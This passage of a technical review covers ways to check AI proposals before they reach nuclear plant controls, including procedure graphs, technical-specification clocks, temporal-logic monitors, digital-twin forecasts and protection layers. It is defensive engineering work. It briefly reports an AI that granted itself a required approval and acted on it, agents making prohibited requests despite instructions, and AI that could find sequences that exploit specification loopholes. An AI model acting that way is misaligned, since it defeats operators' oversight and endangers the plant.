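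BuildLink, an earlier system by Park and colleagues, links emergency procedures to past incidents. It converts the procedures into a graph of conditions, plant states and actions. A second graph holds more than 600 event reports filed by American plants with the NRC, broken down into components, causes, outcomes and human actions. The two graphs share their nodes for plant equipment, so an operator looking at a step about a feedwater valve can move directly to past incidents involving the same kind of valve. A language model searches both graphs to answer the operator's questions and gives identifiers for its evidence.

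In BuildLink, a missing link keeps the operator from seeing a relevant passage. If the same kind of graph determines which actions an AI may take, a missing link can block a necessary action.

### Translating sentences into screen operations

Even a complete graph of a procedure does not show how to carry out a step in a digital control room, where the operator may have to open several screens to find one reading. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) mapped these screens. They recorded where people clicked on a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor plant, and used the recordings to build a graph of the screen elements by hand. Each node has a name and a position on the screen, and each link shows that one element lies inside another.

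The software looks up the element named in a sentence of the procedure and finds the path to it. For example, one instruction is to check whether a pressure reading is 13.86 megapascals. The path to that reading runs from the starting screen to the flowchart, then to the nuclear island (the part of the plant around the reactor), and then to one system's page. The software then follows this path, making the clicks itself.

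Xiao and colleagues compared the software with six graduate students who had trained on the simulator. The students worked through five scenarios with 29 checks in all, under time pressure, with a reward for the fastest. The software was faster in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). Xiao and colleagues also report that the software identified with 100% accuracy the steps that required several screen operations.

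These results are narrower than they sound because all 29 instructions are checks of whether a parameter has a certain value. None contains a branch or changes anything in the plant. The software found readings faster than the students did, which is unsurprising because it had a map of the screens and they had to search. The 100% figure is close to true by definition, since a step counts as having several operations when its path on the map has several nodes. Xiao and colleagues say that this classification does not usually need further validation.

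The map is still useful, because a check has to match "feedwater valve" in a sentence to a particular control on a screen. *NuHF Claw* uses AutoGraph for this matching, after a separate program reads 33 plant parameters to diagnose the event. But a map of the screens cannot show whether an action is permitted. It also has to change whenever designers rearrange a screen, and Xiao and colleagues leave adaptation to such changes for later work.

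### Rules based on the state of the plant

Another approach starts from knowledge of the plant instead of the procedure. In *AI-Guided Reasoning-Based Operator Support System for the Nuclear Power Plant Management*, Hanna, Son and Dinh (2021) write this knowledge as logic rules, which software uses to diagnose faults, describe their consequences and generate options for the operator. This older kind of AI does not use a language model. They chose this approach because they consider a plant too complex for anyone to plan every failure and response in advance.

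They use answer set programming, in which engineers list facts and rules and a general-purpose program, called a solver, finds the conclusions that fit all of them. The order of the rules makes no difference. Each action has conditions that must hold before the software may recommend it. Three such rules, put into words, are:

- Start the high-pressure injection pump if reactor pressure is below a set value and the pump is not already running.
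- Conclude that the relief valve is stuck open if it has opened and pressure has kept falling below the level at which it should have closed.
- Close the block valve, which is a backup on the same line, if the relief valve is stuck open.

The third rule uses the conclusion of the second. The software can therefore act on something that no instrument measures.

Hanna, Son and Dinh (2020), in *Benchmarking an AI-Guided Reasoning-Based Operator Support System*, tested the method on the first 142 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. They fed the software 16 variables, including recorded plant measurements, second by second. The accident suits the method because a misleading light was central to it. The relief valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only that a signal to close it had been sent, so the crew believed it was shut.

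The software distinguishes attempted actions from actions that took effect. Its input included an attempt to close the relief valve at 11 seconds. Because pressure kept falling, the software inferred at 16 seconds that the valve was stuck open, and by 30 seconds it was recommending closing the block valve. The real crew closed it after 8,521 seconds, or about 142 minutes. The software also recommended restarting the high-pressure injection that the crew had cut back.

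This is impressive as a demonstration, but Hanna and colleagues chose the variables and wrote the rules for an accident whose course was already known. A fair test would use accidents that the people writing the rules had not seen. Speed might also become a problem. The computation took 96 minutes, so each update took on average

96 × 60 ÷ 8,521 ≈ 0.68 seconds.

That is barely fast enough for one update a second, and a real plant has hundreds of indicators instead of 16. To keep the computation manageable, Hanna and colleagues discarded observations more than a minute old and kept only the conclusions drawn from them. They note that a faster computer or less frequent updates would help.

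Hanna and colleagues say that engineers can formally prove the correctness of systems built this way, but acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether the encoded knowledge is complete. Completeness is the more serious difficulty, because a proof can show that the conclusions follow from the rules but not that every necessary rule was included. Explanations may help people notice gaps, and *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (2020) describes a module that explains the events in the same accident.

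Rules about the plant and a graph of the procedure check different things. Starting a pump may make physical sense and meet all its conditions even though the current procedure does not call for it, and a step may call for a pump that has just failed. To keep AI support within procedures, the software must track both the step the crew has reached and the state of the plant.

### A prototype with 25 permitted actions

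Park and colleagues built a prototype that tries to use both kinds of information. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google language model, to work on a simulated feedwater problem. At each turn, the model receives the simulator's state, the relevant part of the procedure graph and a list of candidate actions. It returns one proposal in a fixed format, with the type of action, the target, a value if the action needs one, and a reason.

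The graph has 99 nodes and 85 edges, or links. The prototype defines 25 types of action, including starting and stopping components, adjusting control valves, choosing branches and moving to the next step. The model can request only these actions, so it cannot make the simulator carry out a new kind of command.

The software then checks whether the proposed action's type and value fit the definitions, and whether the simulator can carry out the action in its present state. If the proposal passes, the simulator carries it out. If not, the software logs the reason for the refusal and leaves the simulator unchanged.

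Park and colleagues report six proposals from a verification run.

| Step | Proposal | Verdict | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Go to the next step | Accepted | The current step became 1.2 |
| 1.2 | Trip the reactor | Refused | Not linked to the current procedure context |
| 2.2 | Set the feedwater control valve to 1 | Accepted | The valve moved to 1 |
| 2.2 | Set the feedwater control valve to 1.5 | Refused | The value must be between 0 and 1 |
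| 2.3 | Choose the branch FALSE | Refused | The graph has no valid transition |
| 2.3 | Choose the branch MAYBE | Refused | The value must be TRUE or FALSE |

Park and colleagues scripted the four cases that were refused to test whether the software would block and record them, and it did. The run therefore shows that the parts of the prototype work together, but two acceptances out of six do not measure how often Gemini makes mistakes.

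The prototype also does not yet perform the most important part of the check, which is comparing each proposal with the current step, its branch condition and its purpose. The graph narrows the list of candidates, which is how the software could refuse a reactor trip at a step where no operator instruction mentioned one, but being on the list is a weak test. At step 2.2, a valve setting of 1 passed because it lies between 0 and 1. A setting of 0 would presumably have passed for the same reason. If the step was meant to increase the flow of feedwater, the software would then have accepted a proposal to shut the valve.

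Refusing MAYBE is more defensible, because the procedure has no branch for that answer and it is better for the software to stop than to guess. But "maybe" is sometimes the correct answer, such as when two flow sensors disagree. A practical design would let the AI report that it cannot tell and hand the question to the operator.

### Two signs of an incomplete graph

The size of the graph suggests that some of it is disconnected. Imagine starting with 99 nodes and no links, which makes 99 separate parts. Each link that an engineer adds can join at most two parts into one, so it lowers the number of parts by one at most. After 85 links, there are at least

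99 − 85 = 14

separate parts. A graph of 99 nodes in a single piece needs at least 98 links, and more if branches meet again or the procedure loops back to an earlier step.

Missing links are not necessarily a fault. Park and colleagues do not say which nodes lack them, and some may stand for alarms or pumps that the simulator contains but the procedure never uses. Leaving those nodes unconnected does little harm. But if a disconnected part of the graph contains a step, neither the AI nor the software can reach that step by following the graph. If it contains an indicator, a condition may have lost its link to the reading it depends on.

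The graph in *OperAItor* (2026), a system for operating chemical processes, has 680 nodes and 1,157 relations, or about 1.7 relations per node, compared with 0.86 in the prototype. The comparison is rough because OperAItor's graph mainly describes equipment, alarms, interlocks and faults, which have many connections to one another, while a procedure is closer to a chain of steps. But even a simple chain has almost one link per node.

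The other sign is that the software refused FALSE at step 2.3, reporting that the graph had no valid transition for that choice. Yet the text of step 2.3 in Park and colleagues' slides has a branch for this case, which sends the operator to step 3.1 if the flow has not been restored. The slide illustrates BuildLink. Park and colleagues say that the prototype builds on BuildLink's graph structure, but the prototype's graph may differ from the one on the slide. They may also have known that the transition was missing and chosen the example for that reason.

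If the prototype's procedure does contain the branch, the missing link causes a wrongful refusal, meaning that the check blocks a useful proposal. Feedwater has failed and the operator's procedure calls for further action at step 3.1, but the check blocks the AI from going there. Worse, a model that has just had FALSE refused may try TRUE, which ends the procedure. The prototype does not yet compare the chosen branch with the plant's condition, so nothing in the check as Park and colleagues describe it would prevent the AI from declaring the problem solved while the steam generators were still losing water.

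Ordinary software could find many such gaps before anyone connects a graph to an AI. It could test whether every step is reachable from the start, whether every condition has a link for each possible answer, and whether every transfer leads to a step that exists. These tests would have flagged a missing FALSE branch at step 2.3. They would not catch a link that leads to the wrong step, or a threshold of 59% where an engineer meant to type 95%. Someone who knows the plant has to check for those errors by comparing the graph with the written procedure, and repeat the comparison after each revision.

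## How are safety conditions written so that software can check them?

A procedure graph can show whether an action belongs to the current step, but safety conditions apply at every step. Engineers therefore write them separately, and software checks each proposed action against all of them. The software can check some conditions using only current readings, but others require a record of earlier events or a forecast.

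### A range on a value

The simplest safety condition keeps a quantity within a range:

minimum ≤ value ≤ maximum.

A safety condition often sets only a minimum or a maximum. For example, the 2021 revision of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants requires the tank that supplies the auxiliary feedwater pumps to hold at least 110,000 gallons. The figure is in square brackets, which means that each plant replaces it with its own. An engineer who copied the bracketed figure into the software could therefore set the wrong limit.

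An allowed range can apply to a command or to the state of the plant. Park and colleagues' prototype accepts valve settings only between 0 and 1, which software can check from the proposal alone. The tank level is different because no proposal sets it directly. Software can refuse to draw more water once the level reading reaches the limit, but that reading does not show whether a pump started now will drain the tank below the limit in an hour.

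The standard interval for verifying the tank level is 12 hours. Software can check it every second, and will then find brief dips that nobody would have recorded. Some will be real and others will be instrument noise, so this kind of rule also needs a minimum duration.

### A condition on plant state

Many requirements depend on what state the plant is in. Engineers can write them as "if the plant is in state S, then R must hold". The auxiliary feedwater system, for example, typically has three trains, each made up of a pump with its valves and piping. The number that must be available is:

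- three in modes 1, 2 and 3;
- one, with a motor-driven pump, in mode 4 if the crew relies on a steam generator to remove heat;
- none otherwise.

The NRC defines these modes mostly by instrument readings. In mode 3, hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant is at 350°F or above. In mode 4, hot shutdown, the coolant is between 200°F and 350°F. Software can work out the mode from these readings, but no instrument shows which cooling system the crew is relying on, so someone has to enter that.

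These specifications are easier to encode than procedures. They include a section on how AND and OR combine, with indentation to show which conditions belong together. Words such as "operable" are harder to encode. At some plants, a train still counts as operable while the crew is using it to control steam generator level, as long as someone can realign it by hand. A rule that treated a train as inoperable whenever one of its valves left its normal position would block actions that the licence allows.

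### A condition with a clock

The time that a limiting condition for operation allows can depend on what is missing, as it does for auxiliary feedwater.

| Out of service | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|
| One steam supply to the turbine-driven pump | Restore it within 7 days |
| One train, for any other reason | Restore it within 72 hours |
| One steam supply and one motor-driven train | Restore either within 24 or 48 hours, depending on the plant |
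| Two trains, in any other combination | Reach hot standby within 6 hours and hot shutdown within 18 |
| All three trains | Start restoring one immediately |

If the crew misses one of the first three deadlines, the 6-hour and 18-hour limits apply. Both start at the same moment, so the crew has 18 hours in total, not 24.

The last row is an exception that simple software could easily get wrong. When no trains are available, the specifications suspend the requirement to shut down, because a shutdown would create a need for auxiliary feedwater. A general rule such as "if the limit is not met, shut down" would require a shutdown when that feedwater is unavailable.

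Each plant's safety analysis determines whether it has 24 or 48 hours. EXCEL Services' *TSTF-412, Rev. 3* (2007), which proposed this part of the requirement, gave 48 hours to plants whose remaining equipment could still deliver all the water needed after a feedwater or steam line break, assuming nothing else failed. Plants with less capacity got 24 hours.

Several of these clocks can run at once. The condition for software is

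current time ≤ start time + allowed time, for every clock that is running.

Suppose that a motor-driven train fails at hour 0. The crew has until hour 72 to restore it. At hour 10, the AI proposes closing one of the steam supplies to the turbine-driven pump. On its own, this action would start a clock of 7 days, and a check that looked at each proposal separately would probably accept it. But because a train is already out, the action also starts the clock for the combination. At a plant with the 24-hour limit, the earliest deadline moves from hour 72 to

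10 + 24 = 34.

If the AI instead proposes isolating the other motor-driven train, two trains will be out and the plant will have to reach hot standby by hour 16. To predict this, the software needs a list of the equipment already out, the time each clock started, and a table of the equipment each action would disable. It adds the proposed losses to the existing ones and looks up the combination. A sensible check would block isolation of the second train and, for the steam supply, show the crew the new deadline before they decided.

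A clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant does not meet the requirement, which may be hours after a pump failed. The software therefore has to get start times from the operators' log rather than from sensors.

Nor does each failure simply get a fresh clock. Suppose that a second train fails at hour 60 and the crew repairs the first at hour 63. A timer attached to the second train would allow 72 hours from its own failure, until hour 132. The NRC instead allows the original 72 hours plus 24, or 72 hours from discovery of the second failure, whichever ends sooner:

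min(0 + 72 + 24, 60 + 72) = 96.

Even if software times each failure correctly, a plant could alternate between failures and run indefinitely without ever having all its equipment available. The specifications forbid this and require plants to limit the total time they run this way, so software must track that total too. AI that searches for ways to keep a plant running could find such a sequence.

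At plants with an approved programme, the allowed time can also depend on a calculation of current risk, up to 30 days. Software at those plants has to look up the current allowed time instead of storing 72 hours as a constant.

### Rules about order and elapsed time

Other rules concern timing and the order of actions, such as "never open valve A until valve B has been closed for ten minutes". Engineers often write these in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logical terms such as "and" and "not". *RTAMT* (2025), a paper on monitors for robots and other physical systems, describes a common version called signal temporal logic, which combines the time operators with numerical conditions on measured signals.

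The main operators each come with a time interval, counted from now:

- "Always P" means that P holds at every moment in the interval.
- "Eventually P" means that P holds at some moment in the interval.
- "P until Q" means that Q becomes true at some moment in the interval, and P holds up to then.

*Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) derives "eventually" and "always" from "until". "Eventually P" is the same as "true until P", and "always P" means that "eventually not P" is false. A numerical condition is true when some function of the readings is zero or more, so "level at least 20%" becomes level − 20 ≥ 0.

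The "until" in the valve rule is a trap. A literal translation would be

(A stays shut) until (B has been closed for ten minutes).

Once B has been closed for ten minutes, this formula is satisfied and no longer restricts A. If someone reopens B the next day, the AI may open A anyway. The formula also fails if nobody closes B during the interval, even if A stays shut throughout. The engineer almost certainly meant something else:

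always: if A opens at time t, then B was closed at every moment from t − 10 minutes to t.

Software can evaluate this version by storing only the time at which B last closed. Suppose B closes at 9:00, opens briefly at 9:06 and closes again at 9:07. If the AI proposes opening A at 9:12, the software rejects the proposal because B has been closed continuously for only five minutes. It could accept the proposal at 9:17.

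The result also depends on how often the software reads the valve. If it reads once a minute and valve B opens for 20 seconds between readings, the software will count ten unbroken minutes that did not happen. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) expresses intervals in whole time steps. Ten minutes is then 10 steps at one reading a minute and 600 at one a second, so a rule copied unchanged from one system to another can change its meaning.

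People usually translate requirements into temporal logic by hand. Language models can help, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that the models make errors and need human supervision. The paper presents a method for testing whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The test is useful because rules that are sensible separately can conflict. For example, one rule might require a feedwater valve to stay at least 10% open whenever the reactor is at power, and another might require it to close within five seconds of an isolation signal. If the signal arrives at full power, no action satisfies both rules.

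### From a written clause to a monitor

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a written policy into a monitor, software that checks events against rules as they happen. Its examples come from medical evacuation, military supply and data protection, but most of the method would also work in a plant.

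They first turn everything the AI does into a stream of events, each with a time, the person or system that acted, the tool it used and the details of the request. They then rewrite each clause as a condition on those events. One such condition is:

if a flight launches, then it received clearance within the last 360 minutes, and launch authority within the last 360 minutes, and, if the casualty is urgent, the casualty report arrived within the last 60 minutes.

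They split this into three formulas and run them on MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. Before an action takes effect, the software applies it to a copy of the simulated world, checks the rules in that copy, and undoes the action. The real action goes ahead only if it broke no rule in the copy.

To test the translation, they compared MonPoly with their own monitor on 18 sequences of actions. Both found violations at the same six moments. Another program, DejaVu, found only five. The version they used cannot express time limits, so it missed a launch that had every clearance but came too late.

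A similar clause for feedwater might be "isolate a train only if someone has confirmed within the last 60 minutes that the other two are available". It matters who confirms this, because in one of Kekatos and colleagues' tests, the AI granted itself the authority that a rule required and then acted on it. They fixed this by counting only approvals from someone other than the AI.

Another error came from a mismatch in names. One rule looked up an authority by the recipient's group and another by the recipient's own name, so the monitor refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type. The hand-written tests missed this error, and only random variations generated by the software revealed it. Plants are prone to the same error because "auxiliary feedwater pump B" may have one name in a procedure and an equipment number in the control system.

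Rules also need a convention for missing data. Kekatos and colleagues treat a condition as false if the information it needs is missing. The rules "open A only if B is closed" and "do not open A if B is open" are equivalent when every sensor works, but if the position of B is unknown, the first blocks the action under this convention and the second allows it. Engineers should therefore write rules so that missing information leads to a refusal, or add an explicit "unknown" value.

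### A condition on the predicted course of the plant

An action can satisfy every rule about the present and the past and still cause trouble five minutes later. A digital twin, which is a running simulation of the plant, can help to find such actions. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe the method for process plants. The software copies the plant's current state into the twin, applies the proposed action there and runs the simulation forward. For a lower limit, the condition is

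predicted value ≥ limit + margin, at every moment of the forecast.

Engineers have to choose how far ahead to forecast. A few minutes would cover the dip in steam generator level after a power cut, but not the slow draining of a tank.

*Framework for Operator Manipulation Validation System using Plant Parameter Prediction* (Bae and Lee, 2019), an early nuclear proposal, instead compares two forecasts to detect operators' mistakes in an emergency. If an operator does something the current step does not call for, the software predicts what will happen with that action and what would have happened without it. If the operator omits an action or does the wrong one, the second forecast assumes that the operator followed the procedure. The software warns the operator if the critical safety functions are in a worse state in the first forecast than in the second. The comparison remains useful even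 when every option breaks a limit, whereas a fixed threshold would make the software reject them all.

The forecasts assume that the operator takes no further action, which Bae and Lee acknowledge can misrepresent the operator's intentions. In the running example, a crew might cut power and start the standby pump a minute later. A forecast that omits the pump would underestimate the level, and the software might flag a good plan as a mistake.

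Another problem is that the detailed programs used in safety analysis are accurate but too slow, so Bae and Lee propose neural networks trained in advance for different situations. The software would choose a network based on the current procedure and the plant's state. If the crew is following the wrong procedure, the forecast may also come from the wrong network.

### Comparing the forecast with what happens

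The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) keeps using its forecast after the action begins. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes a test on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor, in which one of the two main pumps slows to half speed over 50 seconds. If nobody responds, the centre of the fuel reaches 698.8°C, above the 685°C limit the researchers set for the test.

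NAMAC assumes that no sensor measures this temperature directly. One neural network estimates it from sodium temperatures at three places. Another predicts the highest temperature that would follow from each possible adjustment of the second pump. Both learned from 1,024 simulated runs of 200 seconds each. For each adjustment, NAMAC then calculates

margin = limit − predicted maximum temperature.

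It recommended running the second pump at 150% of its normal speed immediately, which gave the largest margin:

685 − 664.1 = 20.9°C.

In the simulator, the temperature peaked at 655.5°C. The prediction was 8.6°C too high, which is an error in the safe direction.

Once the pump has changed speed, a part of NAMAC called the discrepancy checker compares the predicted temperature with the current estimate. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it signals for a reactor shutdown. This can work even if nobody knows why the forecast was wrong. However, the current estimate comes from a network trained on the same simulations as the forecasting network. If those simulations are inaccurate, both networks might make the same error, which the checker would miss.

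Forecasts became much less reliable outside the training data. When the pump slowed faster than in any training run, NAMAC classed a significant share of unsafe outcomes as safe. Lin and colleagues expected that the discrepancy checker would have caught these errors, but they left it out of this part of the test. They also assumed negligible sensor error and paused the simulator while NAMAC did its calculations, whereas a real plant would have kept changing.

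### How wide should the margin be?

NAMAC accepts any adjustment with a positive margin. This does little harm when software picks the best of many options, but a check that evaluates one proposal at a time has to allow for error.

Suppose that the AI in the running example proposes a quick power cut. The twin predicts that the steam generator level will dip to 22% and then recover. The automatic trip is at 20%, and the combined error of the level measurement and the model is 3 percentage points. The lowest credible level is

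22 − 3 = 19%.

This is below 20%, so the software refuses the proposal. It would need a predicted minimum of at least 23% to accept.

The 3 points might consist of 1 point of instrument error and 2 points of model error. If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely to be at their worst together, so engineers often combine them as √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2. The lowest credible level would then be 19.8%, and the software would still refuse. Delay also matters because the level is falling by 2 points a minute. If the twin takes 30 seconds to run, the actual level will be about 1 point lower than the forecast assumed.

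Most refusals this close to the limit are unnecessary. If the errors follow a normal distribution and 3 points is two standard deviations, a predicted minimum of 22% means a 9% chance that the level will fall below 20%, so the power cut would be harmless 91% of the time.

To illustrate the drawback of a wider margin, suppose 1,000 proposals have predicted minimum levels spread evenly from 15% to 35%, with the same distribution of errors.

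| Margin, in points | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 81 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 151 |
| 4.5 | 0.03 | 225 |

About 750 of the 1,000 proposals are harmless, so a 3-point margin blocks roughly one harmless proposal in five. Widening it to 4.5 points would prevent about 0.6 more wrongful acceptances but cause 74 more wrongful refusals. That doesn't look worthwhile when the worst likely result is an avoidable trip, especially since the level keeps falling while the crew looks for another option. It might be worthwhile for a limit that protects the fuel. If the model were more accurate, with errors half as large, a 1.5-point margin would roughly halve both the wrongful acceptances and the wrongful refusals in the 3-point row.

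The spread of proposals is invented, so an AI that usually stayed far from the limit would have fewer proposals refused. In a small test of a language model by Kekatos and colleagues, the monitor refused an average of 4.6 requests per episode when nobody was trying to manipulate the model, and 2.4 when somebody was. Refusals can therefore occur mainly during ordinary work, although the model could often try another route.

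### Rules and simulations compared

| | Rules | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects | Forbidden values, wrong plant states, missing equipment, broken time limits | Harmful effects that develop after the action |
| Misses | Anything for which nobody wrote a rule | Effects that the model gets wrong |
| Time per proposal | Very short for simple rules | Much longer, even for a short forecast |
| Preparation | Writing rules and revising them when the plant changes | Building a model, collecting data and comparing it with the plant |

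The difference in speed can be large. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor took about 5 millionths of a second per event, but Hanna and colleagues' more elaborate rules took about two-thirds of a second per update. A plant can therefore apply its rules first and simulate only the proposals that pass. Vyas and colleagues recommend this order when an action changes both the plant's operating mode and its settings. They warn that the software must keep the two stages separate, or the AI may respond to a bad setting by changing a mode that was correct. For slow actions, they also recommend comparing the forecast with the plant during the action, much as NAMAC does.

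The best way to check an AI model's proposals may depend on the plant and the model. *OperAItor* compared five methods and found that none was best in every case. Whichever method a plant uses, its interlocks and protection system still take precedence over the check.

Simulation cannot replace limiting conditions, even with a perfect model. If the AI proposes isolating a second auxiliary feedwater train at full power, the digital twin will show the plant running normally, because nothing in the forecast requires auxiliary feedwater. The limit keeps auxiliary feedwater available in case of an accident. A simulation would reveal the danger only if engineers also simulated that accident, and they would have to do the same for every other accident the limits cover.

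## Where does the check sit, and what happens when it refuses a proposal?

The check should sit between the AI and the plant's control system, with no way around it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for customer-service AI and proves mathematically that it applies its rules correctly. The guarantee holds only if the check receives true information, every command that matters passes through it, and the rules are right. If the AI had another route to a valve, such as a maintenance terminal, the proof would offer little protection.

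### One proposal, five tests

Suppose that the steam generator level in the running example has fallen to 34%, seven minutes from the automatic trip. The AI proposes opening the feedwater valve from 50% to 70%. The software should apply this rule:

accept = well formed AND within the AI's authority AND permitted by the procedure step AND consistent with safety conditions now AND consistent with them in the forecast.

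| Part of the rule | What the software tests here | A proposal it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The valve exists, and 70% is between 0 and 100% | Open the valve to 170% |
| Authority | The AI may request feedwater valve changes | Lower the level at which the reactor trips |
| Procedure step | The current step calls for more feedwater | Start a pump when the step only asks for a comparison of readings |
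| Conditions now | No signal to isolate the steam generator is present | Open the valve just after such a signal |
| Forecast | The predicted minimum level, less the margin for error, stays above 20% | Cut power quickly at 23% |

*OperAItor* includes a set of tests, called ADMIT, that also requires evidence. The AI must cite measurements from a record the software keeps, and its own diagnosis does not count. For the feedwater valve, it could cite the falling level but not its belief that a pump has failed.

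Some tests have no clear answer. For example, if two level sensors disagree, the forecast has no reliable starting point. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) defines three verdicts, which are allow, refuse, and escalate for cases the software cannot settle. A plant could refuse a proposal if any test fails, send it to the operator if none fails but at least one is unclear, and accept it only if it passes all five.

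### Why the rule belongs in separate code

Separate code can enforce a limit even when the AI does not follow it, although it would be easier to write the rules into the AI's instructions and rely on the AI to follow them. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) gives an example. A user told an AI to tilt the stage of a simulated electron microscope to 95°, and the AI requested that angle. The code allowed at most 80°, so it refused, and the command never reached the microscope. The code checks only the requested values, so no argument from the AI can change the result. Dos Reis and Dravid call this "bounded execution" rather than safety, since an instrument also needs hardware interlocks, operator approval and local rules.

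Putting rules in an AI's instructions reduces violations. In situations where violations were a risk, *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that AI made forbidden requests more than 98% of the time without the rules. With the rules in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 still did so 13–15% of the time. The rate can be much higher if the AI lacks the facts it needs to apply a rule, such as the current level when it has been told to keep the level above 20%. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), instructions reduced violations only from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases.

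Telling the AI to ask first has similar limits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction to stop and ask before certain changes. With the instruction, GPT-5.4 caused unwanted side effects in 5.2% of tasks, down from 18.3%, but it also achieved the goal in fewer tasks, 79.1% compared with 95.7%. All these tests concentrate on difficult cases, so they overstate how often an AI would break rules in routine work, although difficult cases are the main reason plants need checks.

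Violations may also go unnoticed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline test in which the booking software carried out any properly formed command, even one the airline's policy prohibited. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o mini, an old model, the database ended up wrong without any error message. The newer GPT-5.2 also attempted prohibited changes. Adding four small checks in code raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, although Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. Refusals can therefore improve results as well as prevent harm, because they give the AI a chance to correct itself.

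*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls reliance on instructions alone "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends hard mechanisms wherever the rule is precise enough. A plant can enforce a valve's range this way, but for a rule like "raise power gradually" it has to rely on instructions and the operator's judgement until someone sets a numerical limit.

### From an accepted command to the valve

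In the simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor*, an accepted request from the AI may still not move the valve, because the plant has a fixed order of authority. The ordinary controller calculates a command from its measurements, and an accepted AI request can change that command. The protection system can then override the result, and the equipment carries out only what it is physically able to do.

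Here is how this might work for the feedwater valve, with invented numbers for how far open it should be.

| Situation | Ordinary controller | After the AI's request | After the protection system | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 55% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| An isolation signal arrives | 55% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| The valve is stuck | 55% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| The valve is stuck and an isolation signal arrives | 55% | 70% | 0% | 50% |

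In the last row, the protection system makes the right decision but the valve cannot carry it out. Plants therefore usually have another valve that can close the same line. A stuck valve is also one of the more likely reasons the level is falling, so the AI may well be trying to move the stuck valve.

*OperAItor* lets the AI change a controller's target but not set valve positions. The controller then moves the valve. The restriction is sensible, but it adds another way for an accepted command to do nothing, because a higher target has no effect if the valve is already fully open.

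Software therefore has to record what happened as well as what it accepted. Sankar and colleagues' software records each command just before sending it, and later adds whether the command succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. If the outcome is unknown, the software does not automatically resend the command. If "open the valve by 20 points" moved a valve from 50% to 70% but the confirmation got lost, resending the command would open the valve to 90%. "Open the valve to 70%" is safer because repeating it changes nothing.

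### Why the protection system needs its own sensors and logic

One of the faults in *OperAItor* makes a sensor report the reactor's pressure as 1.2 bar lower than it is. Normal pressure is 3.0 bar, and the protection system stops the plant at 4.35. At that point the faulty sensor shows

4.35 − 1.2 = 3.15 bar,

which looks almost normal. An AI and a check that relied on this sensor would see little wrong. If the protection system relied on it too, it would not act until the true pressure reached 5.55 bar. In the simulation, it reads the true pressure directly. Real sensors can all fail, so real protection systems use several of their own.

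Shared parts can cancel most of the benefit of having two layers. Suppose that the check wrongly accepts one harmful proposal in 100, and the protection system fails to act one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a harmful proposal gets past both with probability

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But if both layers use a sensor that is wrong one time in 1,000, and this error disables both, the probability rises to about one in 1,000.

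*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, lists traditional ways to make shutdown systems dependable, including diversity (using different designs so that one fault does not disable them all), analogue backups, and formal methods. Bye says these systems do not seem ready for AI. An AI engineer might be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

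Bye considers AI more acceptable elsewhere in the plant if its inputs and outputs are confined and the safety claim rests on conventional systems. In practice, analysts could assume that the AI requests the worst command its interface allows and that the check accepts it. If the interlocks and protection system can handle that command, the safety case does not depend on the AI. Otherwise, the plant should probably narrow the interface.

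### Starting without access to the controls

A plant does not have to let AI issue commands from the start. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a gradual approach at a detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The ALICE experiment needs this detector to know when particles collide, and cannot record physics data without it. Operators work in shifts around the clock, follow written procedures and often have to diagnose faults quickly, so their work has much in common with that of plant control room operators.

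At first, the assistant would only read measurements, alarm histories and documents. Later, it would offer "Quick Commands", buttons for procedures that experts have approved beforehand, with limits on their parameters. One might reset a particular set of circuit boards under conditions known to be safe. Only operators with the right role could use a button. The assistant would explain why it suggested the command and show the low-level operations involved, and the operator would have to confirm it. Separate software would check the state of the equipment and block the command if, for example, the particle beam was in an unexpected condition.

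The software should make this last check after the operator confirms, because conditions can change while the operator is reading. In the running example, the level falls 2 percentage points if the operator thinks for a minute.

A short list of commands is also much easier to test than free choice. Ten commands with six yes-or-no preconditions each have

10 × 2⁶ = 640

combinations, and software could try them all. The drawback is that experts can approve commands only for situations they have foreseen. For those situations, ordinary software could often run the procedure too, so the AI's main contribution would be to help the operator find the right button.

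Mermer and colleagues have no results yet, but they plan to have operators rate each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect while the assistant is read-only. A plant that copied the plan could use the ratings to decide when to add the first button, but it should choose the required score before seeing them.

### What to do after a refusal

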